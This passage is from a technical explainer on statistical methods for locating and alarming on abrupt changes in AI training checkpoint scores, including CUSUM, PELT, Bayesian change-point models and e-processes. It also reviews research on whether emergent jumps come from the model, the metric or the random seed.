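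The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, test makes it easy to calculate how much searching every position raises the risk of a false alarm. It is meant for curves without a trend. For each position k, it takes the sum of the first k scores, subtracts k times the overall average, and divides by σ√n. Without a change, the result should stay near zero. At a position fixed beforehand in the middle of a long curve, a value beyond 0.98 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. If the developer takes the largest value over all positions, the limit has to rise to 1.36. Keeping it at 0.98 would produce a false alarm on about 29% of curves in which nothing changed.

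The same problem affects a developer who locates a change and then checks it with an ordinary test. In *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) simulated curves of 2,000 points with no changes and found that ordinary tests at the located positions gave too many false positives. Their correction considers only data sets in which the search would have found a change at that position, and calculates how often those would show a difference as large as the observed one by chance.

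Another solution is to find the change with every second score and test it with the others. This is valid, but each stage uses only half the data, and the method detected fewer real changes in simulations by Jewell and colleagues. AI developers can do better by going back to score several unevaluated checkpoints on each side of the suspected change, then applying an ordinary statistical test to those new scores.

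### When noise carries over

The calculations so far assume that noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next. It may not be, because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training. A temporary disturbance can then push several scores in a row above the trend, which looks like a step. If the noise in consecutive scores has a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation fades geometrically as checkpoints get further apart, the standard error of a long average is about 1.7 times its value under independence.

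In climate research, for example, some analyses found that global warming had accelerated again since the 1970s, but Grantham and colleagues point out that the evidence stops being significant once the model allows for correlation between years. The acceleration would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. Ignoring correlation can also lead to too few change points rather than too many, according to *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021).

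A developer can estimate the correlation between neighbouring scores along with the jumps and trend. It can also predict each score from the one before and look for jumps in the prediction errors, which should be roughly independent. Smoothing the curve first increases the correlation, since each five-checkpoint average shares four of its five scores with the next.

### Searching for several changes

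A long run may contain several jumps, and the developer rarely knows how many. *Penalised search* takes the curve and a penalty λ for each change, and looks for the set of positions that minimises

½ Σ(score − average of its segment)² + λ × (number of changes).

The output is a list of change points. In this basic form each segment is flat, but a developer can also fit sloped segments.

The result depends heavily on the penalty λ. For the 12 scores above, a penalty of 20 gives one change, after the sixth score. A penalty of 5 gives three, because the search also splits the gentle rise in each half into two flat segments. A change that appears across a wide range of penalties is more convincing than one that appears only at a particular value. In this example, any penalty from 6 to 384 gives the same single change.

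Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible, because n scores can be divided into segments in 2^(n−1) ways, which is 2,048 for 12 checkpoints but about 6 × 10^26 for 90. *Binary segmentation* instead finds the best single change, splits the curve there, and repeats the search within each part until no further change improves the fit by more than the penalty for adding it.

This shortcut works poorly when a curve goes up and comes back down. In the invented run of false reports, which has little overall trend, a model with no change has a BIC of 52.6. The best single change, after step 2,500, lowers it only to 50.8. Under a slightly stricter rule, the shortcut would stop there and report nothing. A search for both changes at once finds the episode easily, because two changes, after steps 2,500 and 4,500, lower the BIC to 30.3.

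An algorithm called PELT can find the best combination of change points exactly, without trying them all. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied it to 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, using a measure of how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer of the network to the next. For the model with 410 million parameters, PELT found one change at step 256, where the average rose from 40 to 66. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, it found none, although the measure reached about 291 early in training and was close to zero from step 4,000 onwards. The high values were probably artefacts of the curve fitting behind the measure. Still, reporting only "no change point" would misrepresent that curve, so a developer should always look at the plot.

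### Bayesian change-point models

The methods above give a best position but little indication of how certain it is. A *Bayesian* model starts with assumptions about how many changes are likely and how large they tend to be, updates them using the scores, and returns a probability for each possible position and each number of changes. For the 12 made-up scores, moving the step one checkpoint in either direction raises the RSS from 3.9 to 69, so nearly all the probability would fall on the sixth checkpoint. With noisier scores, the probability might spread over four or five checkpoints, and the developer would know to search the training data from all of them.

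In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied such a model to curves showing how GPT-3.5's likely final answer changed with each token it wrote. The model divided each curve into segments with their own levels and slopes. The researchers accepted that a curve contained a change if having at least one was more than nine times as probable as having none. In one case, the most likely answer switched from a correct name to a wrong one at the 34th token.

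The calculation would work the same way for checkpoints, but its probabilities are reliable only if its assumptions hold. If the noise is correlated and the calculation treats it as independent, it may assign a high probability to a change that never happened. Bigelow and colleagues also had to reduce many possible answers to one number, the distance from the starting distribution. A shift between two behaviours equally far from the start would leave that number unchanged.

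### Grammar scores across checkpoints

A developer also has to decide which curves to search. If ten tasks each jump by 30 points at different times, their average rises in ten steps of 3 points and looks like a smooth trend. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) makes this argument about loss curves and looks for hidden jumps by grouping examples that the model learns at similar times.

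In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) searched each of BLiMP's 67 grammatical categories separately. They trained a small model on a corpus of 100 million words and saved checkpoints up to step 30,800, more often at the start. For each category, they tracked the gap in log perplexity between 1,000 grammatical sentences and 1,000 ungrammatical ones. In 24 categories, the model rated the ungrammatical sentences as more likely both early and late in training. In 34, it was right from early on, and in nine it went from wrong to right.

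They then estimated when each gap opened, using a version of CUSUM and the software package *ruptures*, which can also detect changes in the spread or shape of the scores. The two methods often disagreed widely:

| Category | CUSUM (step) | ruptures (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs that can take an object (*causative*) | 30,000 | 8,200 |
| Questions out of complex noun phrases | 28,000 | 9,750 |
| Questions out of embedded questions | 350 | 9,750 |
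| Subjects of transitive verbs | 1,250 | 3,450 |

Every estimate from ruptures fell between steps 3,450 and 9,750, while the CUSUM estimates ranged from 350 to 30,000. Manna and colleagues preferred CUSUM because it distinguished the groups more clearly. On average, it placed the change at about step 5,500 for the categories the model persistently got wrong, 7,400 for those it got right early, and 20,400 for those it got right late. They concluded that much of the model's grammar, both correct and incorrect, settles in an early period that ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000.

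The CUSUM averages only weakly support that conclusion. Of the 24 persistently wrong categories, 15 had estimates at step 350 or 1,250, and only one had an estimate between steps 2,300 and 13,000. Almost none of the estimates were therefore close to the average of 5,500.

The calculation may explain this pattern. Manna and colleagues chose the position where the average gap before and after differed most, without adjusting for how many checkpoints lay on each side. With 20 checkpoints, chance alone moves this difference by 0.75σ when one side has two checkpoints, but by only 0.45σ when each side has ten. The standard version of CUSUM corrects for this. Steady trends make the problem worse. If the gap changes by the same amount b at each of T checkpoints, the difference is bT/2 wherever the curve is split, so noise determines the chosen position, which tends to be near one end. Manna and colleagues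 excluded a few checkpoints at each end, which helps only partly.

The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the groups were defined using the same curves as the change points. A category counted as late if its average gap had the wrong sign early and the right sign late, so a later change point is close to guaranteed. The ruptures estimates fit the proposed early period better, with group averages between about 6,200 and 7,000. Changes in the network's attention layers between steps 4,000 and 6,000 also fit that period.

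### Comparing whole distributions of outputs

All these methods need a score, so someone must first decide what to measure. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) avoids that choice by comparing everything a model writes in response to a prompt. The idea comes from physics, where a *phase transition* is an abrupt change such as water boiling. Physicists usually detect one through an *order parameter*, a simple quantity that differs between the phases, as density does for water and steam. A refusal rate could be the order parameter for a language model, but choosing it requires knowing in advance what will change.

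The method takes the L checkpoints before a candidate position and the L checkpoints after it, and pools the outputs on each side. If p is an output's probability before the position and q its probability after, the dissimilarity is

D = ½ Σ (p − q)² / (p + q),

summed over all possible outputs. D is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if they have no outputs in common. For example, if a model refuses a request 90% of the time before a position and 60% after it, and always uses the same two replies, D is 0.12. Repeating the calculation along the run gives a new curve, and its peaks are the candidate change points. In practice, the number of possible texts is enormous, so Arnold and colleagues estimated D from samples and the probabilities the models gave them.

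They applied this to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, with 1,536 ten-token outputs for each prompt and checkpoint. With L = 6, the outputs changed most at the start of training. There was another peak near step 80,000, around when one layer's parameters also changed quickly.

With L = 1, very short prompts gave clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Arnold and colleagues compared the checkpoints on either side of each peak and found nearly the same outputs, so each peak came from a single checkpoint that had behaved oddly. A larger L averages such outliers away, which suits a search for lasting changes but could hide a short episode of bad behaviour. A developer can use both a small and a large L on the same outputs.

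Different prompts also gave peaks at different times, so the choice of prompts matters even without a score. A peak also doesn't show whether the change was good or bad. A model that starts adding a polite opening to every answer could produce a larger D than one that occasionally starts giving dangerous advice. The method is therefore most useful for choosing which checkpoints to examine closely, in case the test battery has no task for whatever changed.

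## Raising an alarm while training continues

A developer who wants to act on a jump during the run has to judge each score as it arrives, without the later scores that a finished curve would include. Making so many separate judgments also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests at each of 40 checkpoints and sets an alarm threshold that chance alone would cross 5% of the time. If nothing changes during the run, the 800 comparisons produce 800 × 0.05 = 40 false alarms on average. Even with a single test, the chance of at least one false alarm across the 40 checkpoints is 87% if the noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next.

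This is the *repeated-looks problem*. Pooling all the data so far and testing again at each checkpoint doesn't avoid it, because the 5% guarantee of an ordinary test assumes a sample size chosen in advance. Van Meer and Koning (2025) point out in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* that the chance that an ordinary p-value ever falls below 5% is typically much larger than 5%. In the simulated leaderboard data of *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), two ordinary ranking methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% at a single planned look, so their excess errors under monitoring came from the repeated looks alone. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated an ordinary test at every new observation, and it raised false alarms on 67% to 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

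### Gaps from a forecast

Capability scores should rise during training, so an alarm that fires whenever a score rises would be useless. The developer instead monitors the gap between each score and its forecast, made in one of the ways described earlier, and divides it by the gap's usual size:

z = (score − forecast) / σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gap when nothing unusual has happened, so it has to cover answer sampling, checkpoint noise and forecast error. In the invented run of false reports, a straight line through the first six scores forecasts 7.3% for step 3,000, and the model scored 19%. With 400 tasks, answer sampling has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the line's forecast has an error of about 1.2. That makes σ √(1.3² + 1.2²), or 1.8, and z about 6.6. Any sensible rule would raise an alarm at once for a gap this large, but the choice of rule matters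 for smaller shifts.

### A fixed limit

The simplest rule raises an alarm when z exceeds a fixed limit, such as 3. If the gaps are normally distributed, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 740 comparisons, so we would expect about one in the 800 comparisons above. Because each decision uses only the newest score, the rule catches a large jump immediately but misses a series of scores that are all somewhat too high.

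### CUSUM

The cumulative sum introduced earlier for finished curves also has a running version, which adds up the gaps as they arrive:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

At each checkpoint, the developer adds the new gap to the total S, subtracts an allowance k, and resets S to zero if it is negative. The allowance lowers S while the forecasts are accurate. Without the reset, S could fall so far below zero during a long quiet period that it would hide a later change. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h.

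With k = 0.5 and h = 4, seven made-up gaps give:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap z | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Total S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

The alarm sounds at the seventh checkpoint, although no single gap exceeds 2. The change can also be roughly dated to the first checkpoint after the total was last zero, which here is the fourth.

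The allowance should be half the shift that the developer most wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a lasting shift of one standard deviation. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation for the average number of checkpoints between false alarms when the gaps are independent and normal:

(e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²).

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a single test produces a false alarm about once every 340 checkpoints on average, so the chance of a false alarm during a run of 40 checkpoints is roughly one in ten.

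*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a fixed limit of 3 with a CUSUM that has k = 0.5 and h = 5. Both test for shifts in either direction, and the table gives the average number of scores before an alarm.

| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Fixed limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

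CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the fixed limit, with fewer false alarms. The fixed limit is faster only for large jumps, which it detects about one checkpoint sooner. Factories often run both rules together for this reason. A developer can do the same without running any extra tests, but will then get false alarms from both rules.

When a developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint and resumes training, the fault may well return. A *head start*, which means starting the total at h/2 instead of zero, helps detect it sooner. It cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 scores to 6.4, while the average gap between false alarms falls only from 465 scores to 430.

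### The e-process

CUSUM limits how often false alarms happen on average, whereas an *e-process* limits the chance of ever raising one. An e-process is a running measure of the evidence against "no change". It starts at 1, and the developer can check it as often as they like.

Suppose a model should do something harmful in at most 1% of its answers, and the developer fears a rise to 5%. After each answer, the developer multiplies the evidence by the answer's probability at a 5% rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. A harmful answer multiplies the evidence by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a clean answer by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

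This works like a series of bets against the claim that the rate is at most 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the bets are fair. At lower rates the developer loses money on average. *Ville's inequality*, a result from 1939, limits how lucky anyone can get in such a game:

P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Van Meer and Koning explain that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half. The chance of ever multiplying it by 20 is at most 5%. An alarm that sounds when the money reaches 20 times its starting amount therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, no matter how long the training run lasts or how often the developer checks.

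Very few harmful answers are enough to trigger it:

| Harmful answers | The alarm sounds if they all fall within the first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 answers |
| 3 | 47 answers |
| 4 | 87 answers |
| 5 | 127 answers |

Each harmful answer offsets about 39 clean ones, so the evidence grows in the long run only if the true rate is above about 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A model with a rate of 2% breaks the 1% limit, but this e-process will probably never raise an alarm for it. A developer who wants to detect smaller rises can average several e-processes, with alternatives of 2%, 5% and 20%. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that a weighted average of e-processes is itself an e-process, so the guarantee still holds.

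They also show that dividing the logarithm of the limit by the average growth in log evidence per answer gives roughly the expected number of answers before an alarm. At a true rate of 5%, the log evidence grows by 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.041 per answer, so reaching 20 takes about ln 20 / 0.041 = 73 answers. In practice it takes somewhat longer, because the harmful answer that triggers the alarm usually pushes the evidence well past 20.

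### When the change comes late

That estimate assumes that the rate is already 5% when monitoring begins. Suppose instead that 4 of the first 400 answers, collected at 20 per checkpoint, are harmful, which is exactly the permitted 1%. By then the evidence has shrunk to about 0.00005. If the rate now rises to 5%, the evidence has to climb back to its starting value before it can go on to reach 20.

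The developer can avoid much of this delay by starting a new e-process at every checkpoint and taking a weighted average of them. The weights must add up to at most 1, so each new process needs to grow further before it can trigger the alarm alone. The table gives the approximate delay for a change after the twentieth checkpoint.

| Method | Growth needed after the change | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
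| One process from the start | About 400,000-fold | 312 |
| A new process at checkpoint t, with weight 1/(t(t + 1)) | 9,240-fold | 221 |
| A new process at each of 40 checkpoints, with equal weights | 800-fold | 162 |
| Reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1 | 20-fold | 73 |

Equal weights work best of the first three here, but to use them the developer has to know the number of checkpoints in advance. The unequal weights work for a run of any length.

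Resetting appears to detect changes fastest, but it no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves that it still limits how often false alarms occur. If the alarm threshold is 1/α, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α observations. A threshold of 20 therefore guarantees an average wait of only 20 answers, or one checkpoint, although the real wait may be much longer. Raising the threshold to 1,000 guarantees an average of 1,000 answers, but it also increases the detection delay to about 167 answers, much the same as with equal weights.

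CUSUM is this resetting method in another form. If the gaps are normally distributed and the feared shift is one standard deviation, each score multiplies the evidence by e^(z − 0.5), so a CUSUM limit of 4 corresponds to evidence of e^4, or about 55. For the seven gaps in the earlier example, an e-process that started at the first checkpoint and never reset would have reached only e^2.5, or about 12, and would not yet have raised an alarm.

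### A comparison on simulated data

| | Fixed limit | CUSUM | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Limits the chance at each look | Limits the average frequency | Limits the chance of ever having one |
| Small lasting shifts | Slow | Fast | Fast at first, slower after a long quiet period |
| Sudden large jumps | Fastest | About a checkpoint later | Depends on the alternative chosen |
| Information needed to set the limit | Size and shape of the noise | The same, and its correlation over time | None beyond α, but the model of "no change" must hold |

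*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tests an e-process called PITMonitor against seven common detectors. PITMonitor checks a forecasting model for changes in *calibration*, meaning how well its stated probabilities match what happens. It records where each outcome fell in the model's predicted distribution and ranks this position among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, a new position is equally likely to take any rank. PITMonitor bets that new ranks will fall where ranks have fallen most often so far, which is a winning strategy only after a change.

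The comparison used 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. These are the results for an abrupt change:

| Detector | False alarms | Changes detected | Mean delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% | 60 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% | 405 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 |

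The other three detectors raised false alarms on more than 90% of streams. Each detector stopped at its first alarm, so a false alarm also counted as a missed change. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, did poorly because Farran deliberately kept the software's default limit, so its result shows how badly an uncalibrated alarm can behave, but not that the rule itself is bad.

PITMonitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the guaranteed 5% without any calibration data. ADWIN, which compares older and newer data within a window of adjustable length, had fewer false alarms and detected changes sooner. The difference in speed was much larger when the change began in a small part of the data and spread, with ADWIN taking 115 observations to detect it and PITMonitor 1,919. But ADWIN's false-alarm rate was measured on streams of this length, and its built-in guarantee covers only one window at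 a time. A developer with enough past runs to measure false alarms directly may therefore do better with a well-tuned conventional detector, while PITMonitor's e-process is more attractive for a new kind of run with no history.

Farran also warns that PITMonitor can miss brief deviations, because evidence takes time to build up. PITMonitor also raises alarms for improvements, and it assumes a stable process before the change. Raw scores are not stable during training, so the method would have to monitor the differences between the scores and a forecast.

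### Many tests at once

A battery of 20 tests has 20 chances of a false alarm at every checkpoint. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run at 5%, each test gets 0.25%, and its e-process must reach 20/0.05 = 400 instead of 20. For the harmful answers above, this raises the expected time to an alarm from 73 answers to 145.

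The other rules also become less sensitive when applied to many comparisons. For 800 comparisons, the fixed limit has to rise to about 3.8, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 needs a limit of about 7.8 instead of 4. The higher CUSUM limit raises the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 8 checkpoints to 16.

The developer can divide the 5% unequally but has to choose the division before the run. If half goes to the two most important tests, each of their e-processes needs to reach only 80, while each of the other 18 needs to reach 720.

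Averaging the 20 e-processes and raising an alarm when the average reaches 20 is never slower than the equal Bonferroni division, because a single e-process at 400 is enough to bring the average to 20. It can be faster, since five e-processes at 80 would do the same. However, such an alarm shows only that something in the battery has changed, and the developer then has to find out which tests' results changed.

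Some developers may accept a few false alarms as long as most alarms are real. Methods that control the *false discovery rate* limit the expected share of alarms that are false. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) covers a procedure called e-BH, which does this for e-values, the single measurements of evidence from which e-processes are built. With 20 tests and the false discovery rate limited to 5%, one test alone needs an e-value of at least 400 to raise an alarm, but two tests raise alarms if both reach 200, and four do if all reach 100.

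Merging the tests into one average score would avoid the correction for multiple tests, but it can hide the change. Li monitored answer quality on five criteria in six subject areas, with one e-process for each combination. Each of the 30 e-processes had to reach 300 to raise an alarm, which limited the total chance of a false alarm to 10%. When quality fell mildly in one area, the separate processes could detect it, but a process that pooled the areas did not at any of the three testing budgets Li tried.

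### Neighbouring checkpoints

The run lengths above assume that each gap is independent of the last. When noise carries over from one checkpoint to the next, CUSUM adds the related gaps as if they were separate evidence. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give one false alarm every 200 scores gives one every 38 if neighbouring gaps have a correlation of 0.5.

As with a finished curve, the developer can monitor prediction errors instead, which for a correlation of 0.5 are z_t − 0.5 × z_{t−1}. This restores the false-alarm rate but also removes half of any lasting shift. With the same limit, the average delay for a one-deviation shift is about 17 checkpoints, compared with about 7 when the gaps are independent. The delay is longer because correlated scores contain less information.

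The developer can also treat several neighbouring checkpoints as one block. In van Meer and Koning's simulations, blocks reduced the excess false alarms that strong dependence causes. But the developer gets fewer independent looks and may have to wait for a block to finish.

An e-process tolerates some dependence, but its bets must stay fair given everything observed so far. Reusing prompts can break this condition. Suppose a model behaves harmfully on 1% of all prompts, and one such prompt is among the 20 in the battery. If the model fails it every time, the battery shows a 5% rate at every checkpoint, and the e-process passes 20 by the fourth checkpoint, although the model has not changed and its overall rate is within the limit. The developer can draw new prompts for each checkpoint or define "no change" relative to the model's earlier results on these particular prompts.

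### Wrong forecasts

An alarm means that the scores no longer fit the forecast, which may itself be wrong. Even a small error in the forecast can make false alarms much more frequent. Bourazas calculates that a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 scores gives one every 56 if the forecast is too low by a quarter of a standard deviation, and every 15 if the true noise is twice as large as the developer assumed. If the forecast is too high by a quarter of a standard deviation, false alarms come almost 1,000 scores apart, but real changes also take longer to detect.

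An error in the slope is worse because the gap between the score and the forecast grows with each checkpoint. Suppose a developer forecasts a rise of 0.5 points per checkpoint, the score steadily rises by 0.6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. If we leave the noise out of the scores, the gap grows by 0.05 standard deviations per checkpoint, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 raises an alarm at the 23rd checkpoint even though the score never jumped.

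Ville's inequality guarantees a limit on false alarms only if the model of "no change" is right. In tests of AI agent monitoring reported in *E-valuator* (2025), a method that relied on the inequality stayed within its false-alarm limit on one dataset but exceeded it on two others, probably because of errors in the probability ratios, which had to be estimated from data.

A developer can guard against modest forecast errors by testing against a range of forecasts. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as valid if its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below α for every process consistent with the allowed set of forecasts. Li used a simple version, with a slack of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 to allow for error in the estimated baseline. A real change inside the range goes undetected, so the range should be about as wide as the errors of past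 forecasts.

### Alarms on real training runs

Very few researchers have tested these rules on training runs in which they knew when something went wrong. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) did so with small networks that turn images into lists of numbers. Kakati generated the images from known factors and measured at each checkpoint how accurately a simple readout recovered those factors. In 28 of the 41 runs used to test alarms, this accuracy fell at least 0.07 below its peak (on a scale where 1 is perfect), usually abruptly.

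Kakati applied CUSUM, Page–Hinkley and a weighted moving average to signals, such as the training loss, that a developer could record without knowing the factors. The best combinations, chosen afterwards, raised an alarm within ten epochs (5,000 training steps) of the decline in only 9 of the 26 cases that Kakati could score. They also raised alarms in 2 to 7 of the 13 runs without a decline. Most signals kept improving while the networks lost what they had learned.

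One signal did far better by accident, because Kakati had computed it from images grouped using knowledge of the factors, which a real developer would not have. With this signal and limits based on control runs, CUSUM and the moving average caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. The alarm rules were the same as for the other signals, so the choice of signal mattered much more than how the alarm worked.

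The study also shows how hard calibration is. In one version, Kakati used epochs 30 to 60 of each run as its own reference, but 7 of the 26 declines began in that period, so the reference already included part of the change. The other version used separate control runs, four for each network design, and set the limit 10% above the highest value in any of them. Without that extra 10%, a new run with nothing wrong would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding all four controls. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 control runs, which is feasible for small networks but not for frontier models.

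*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) tested a monitor on a severe failure, which is much easier to detect than a gradual change in behaviour. The researchers amplified the weight updates for several steps and tracked the model's loss on a fixed set of examples not used in training. Across 20 seeds, this signal moved sharply during the disturbance and gave no false alarms in normal training.

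Developers who can't afford full-size control runs might set their alarm limits on small models. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* tested an alarm based on the complexity of a network's recorded weight sizes, with a limit set on small image classifiers. On a larger network, the alarm caught every case in which the researchers had frozen most of the layers, but missed cases in which they had removed half the weights or lowered the learning rate. On the small classifiers, a much simpler measure, the average change between successive weight sizes, caught every intervention without false alarms when the timing varied, while the complexity measure missed some and raised alarms in unchanged runs.

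The same researchers tested warnings of sudden spikes in a small language-style model's training loss. A simple measure of the loss curve's roughness gave advance warning of all 23 spikes, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 training steps. At that rate, the 450,000 pretraining steps of the K2 Team's large model would produce about 110 false alarms.

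## Whether a jump lies in the model, the metric or the random seed

A change point or an alarm shows that a score moved faster than expected. The model may have changed just as abruptly, or it may have improved steadily while the scoring rule turned that improvement into a jump. With another seed, the same run might have shown the jump at a different time or not at all.

Most of the evidence comes from a dispute about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They compared separately trained models, whereas a developer who tests checkpoints follows a single training run. Much of the argument still applies to checkpoints, because later checkpoints, like larger models, tend to have a lower loss.

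### Steady improvement and a harsh metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that the metric creates most such jumps. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then

share of answers entirely right ≈ p^L
wrong tokens per answer ≈ L(1 − p).

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

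| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A developer who counts wrong tokens sees the count fall gradually, while one who uses *exact match*, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, sees the model go from barely being able to do the task to usually succeeding.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, the model gets 0.08% of answers entirely right, so it would score zero on a 400-question test 73% of the time. The developer would then conclude that the model lacked the ability.

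Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric can produce a jump, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match scores jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also found that two metrics, exact match and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice answers, accounted for more than 92% of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks.

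This explains many of the reported jumps, but it doesn't rule out real ones. The arithmetic result comes from four models, none of them between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so an abrupt change within that 26-fold gap would be hard to see on any metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

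In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a checkpoint of each model about every 43 billion tokens and compared the checkpoint's scores on 12 English and Chinese datasets with its pretraining loss. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on up to 500 billion tokens each. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

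Scores rose from the start of training on eight datasets. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (mathematics problems).

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, began to improve earlier, as the metric explanation would predict. But part of that improvement does not reflect skill. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets a better score of 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below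 0.75 shows ability, and the models did not reach that until their loss fell below the threshold.

This threshold is a bend rather than a step, as defined earlier, because scores climbed gradually after leaving chance level. The case is also weaker for mathematics than for exam questions, because Du and colleagues marked the GSM8K answers only as right or wrong. The metric could therefore still explain those two thresholds.

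If the threshold depends on loss rather than model size, a developer can train a small model for a long time and look for the threshold there before a large model reaches the same loss. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this team's training data and tokenizer.

### Several measures that shift together

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) studied a far smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Hong and Hong trained it with five seeds for 600 epochs and generated 30,000 characters from each checkpoint. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the number of different misspellings peaked and then collapsed, and statistics on how evenly the correct words were spread through the text shifted. The loss stayed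 smooth throughout. Because so many continuous measures changed together, Hong and Hong concluded that the model had reorganised internally.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The researchers generated text by always taking the most likely character, so a change in one character's probability from 49% to 51% can alter everything that follows. Because this choice acts as a threshold, even continuous measures of the text can jump when the model's probabilities change only slightly.

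Some of the measures are also bound to move together. Hong and Hong counted correct and incorrect words in blocks of 21 words, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, this ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As spelling improves, the first ratio must therefore fall from near 1 and the second rise towards 1. Hong and Hong report this swap as a sign of the transition. A better test would track the probability that the model gives to whole words in text it has not seen, because that doesn't depend on how the output is generated.

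### Two groups of training runs

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that variation between random seeds can explain jumps, a possibility both sides had overlooked. Studies of scale usually train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on problems longer than any in training. At many sizes the results were *bimodal*, meaning that the runs formed two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did well, with few in between.

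As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from the low group to the high one. For example, suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and the chance of success at three successive sizes is 30%, 45% and 60%. The average score rises smoothly from 31% to 43% to 56%, but the most common score is 5% at the first two sizes and 90% at the third. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump at a point that depends partly on luck.

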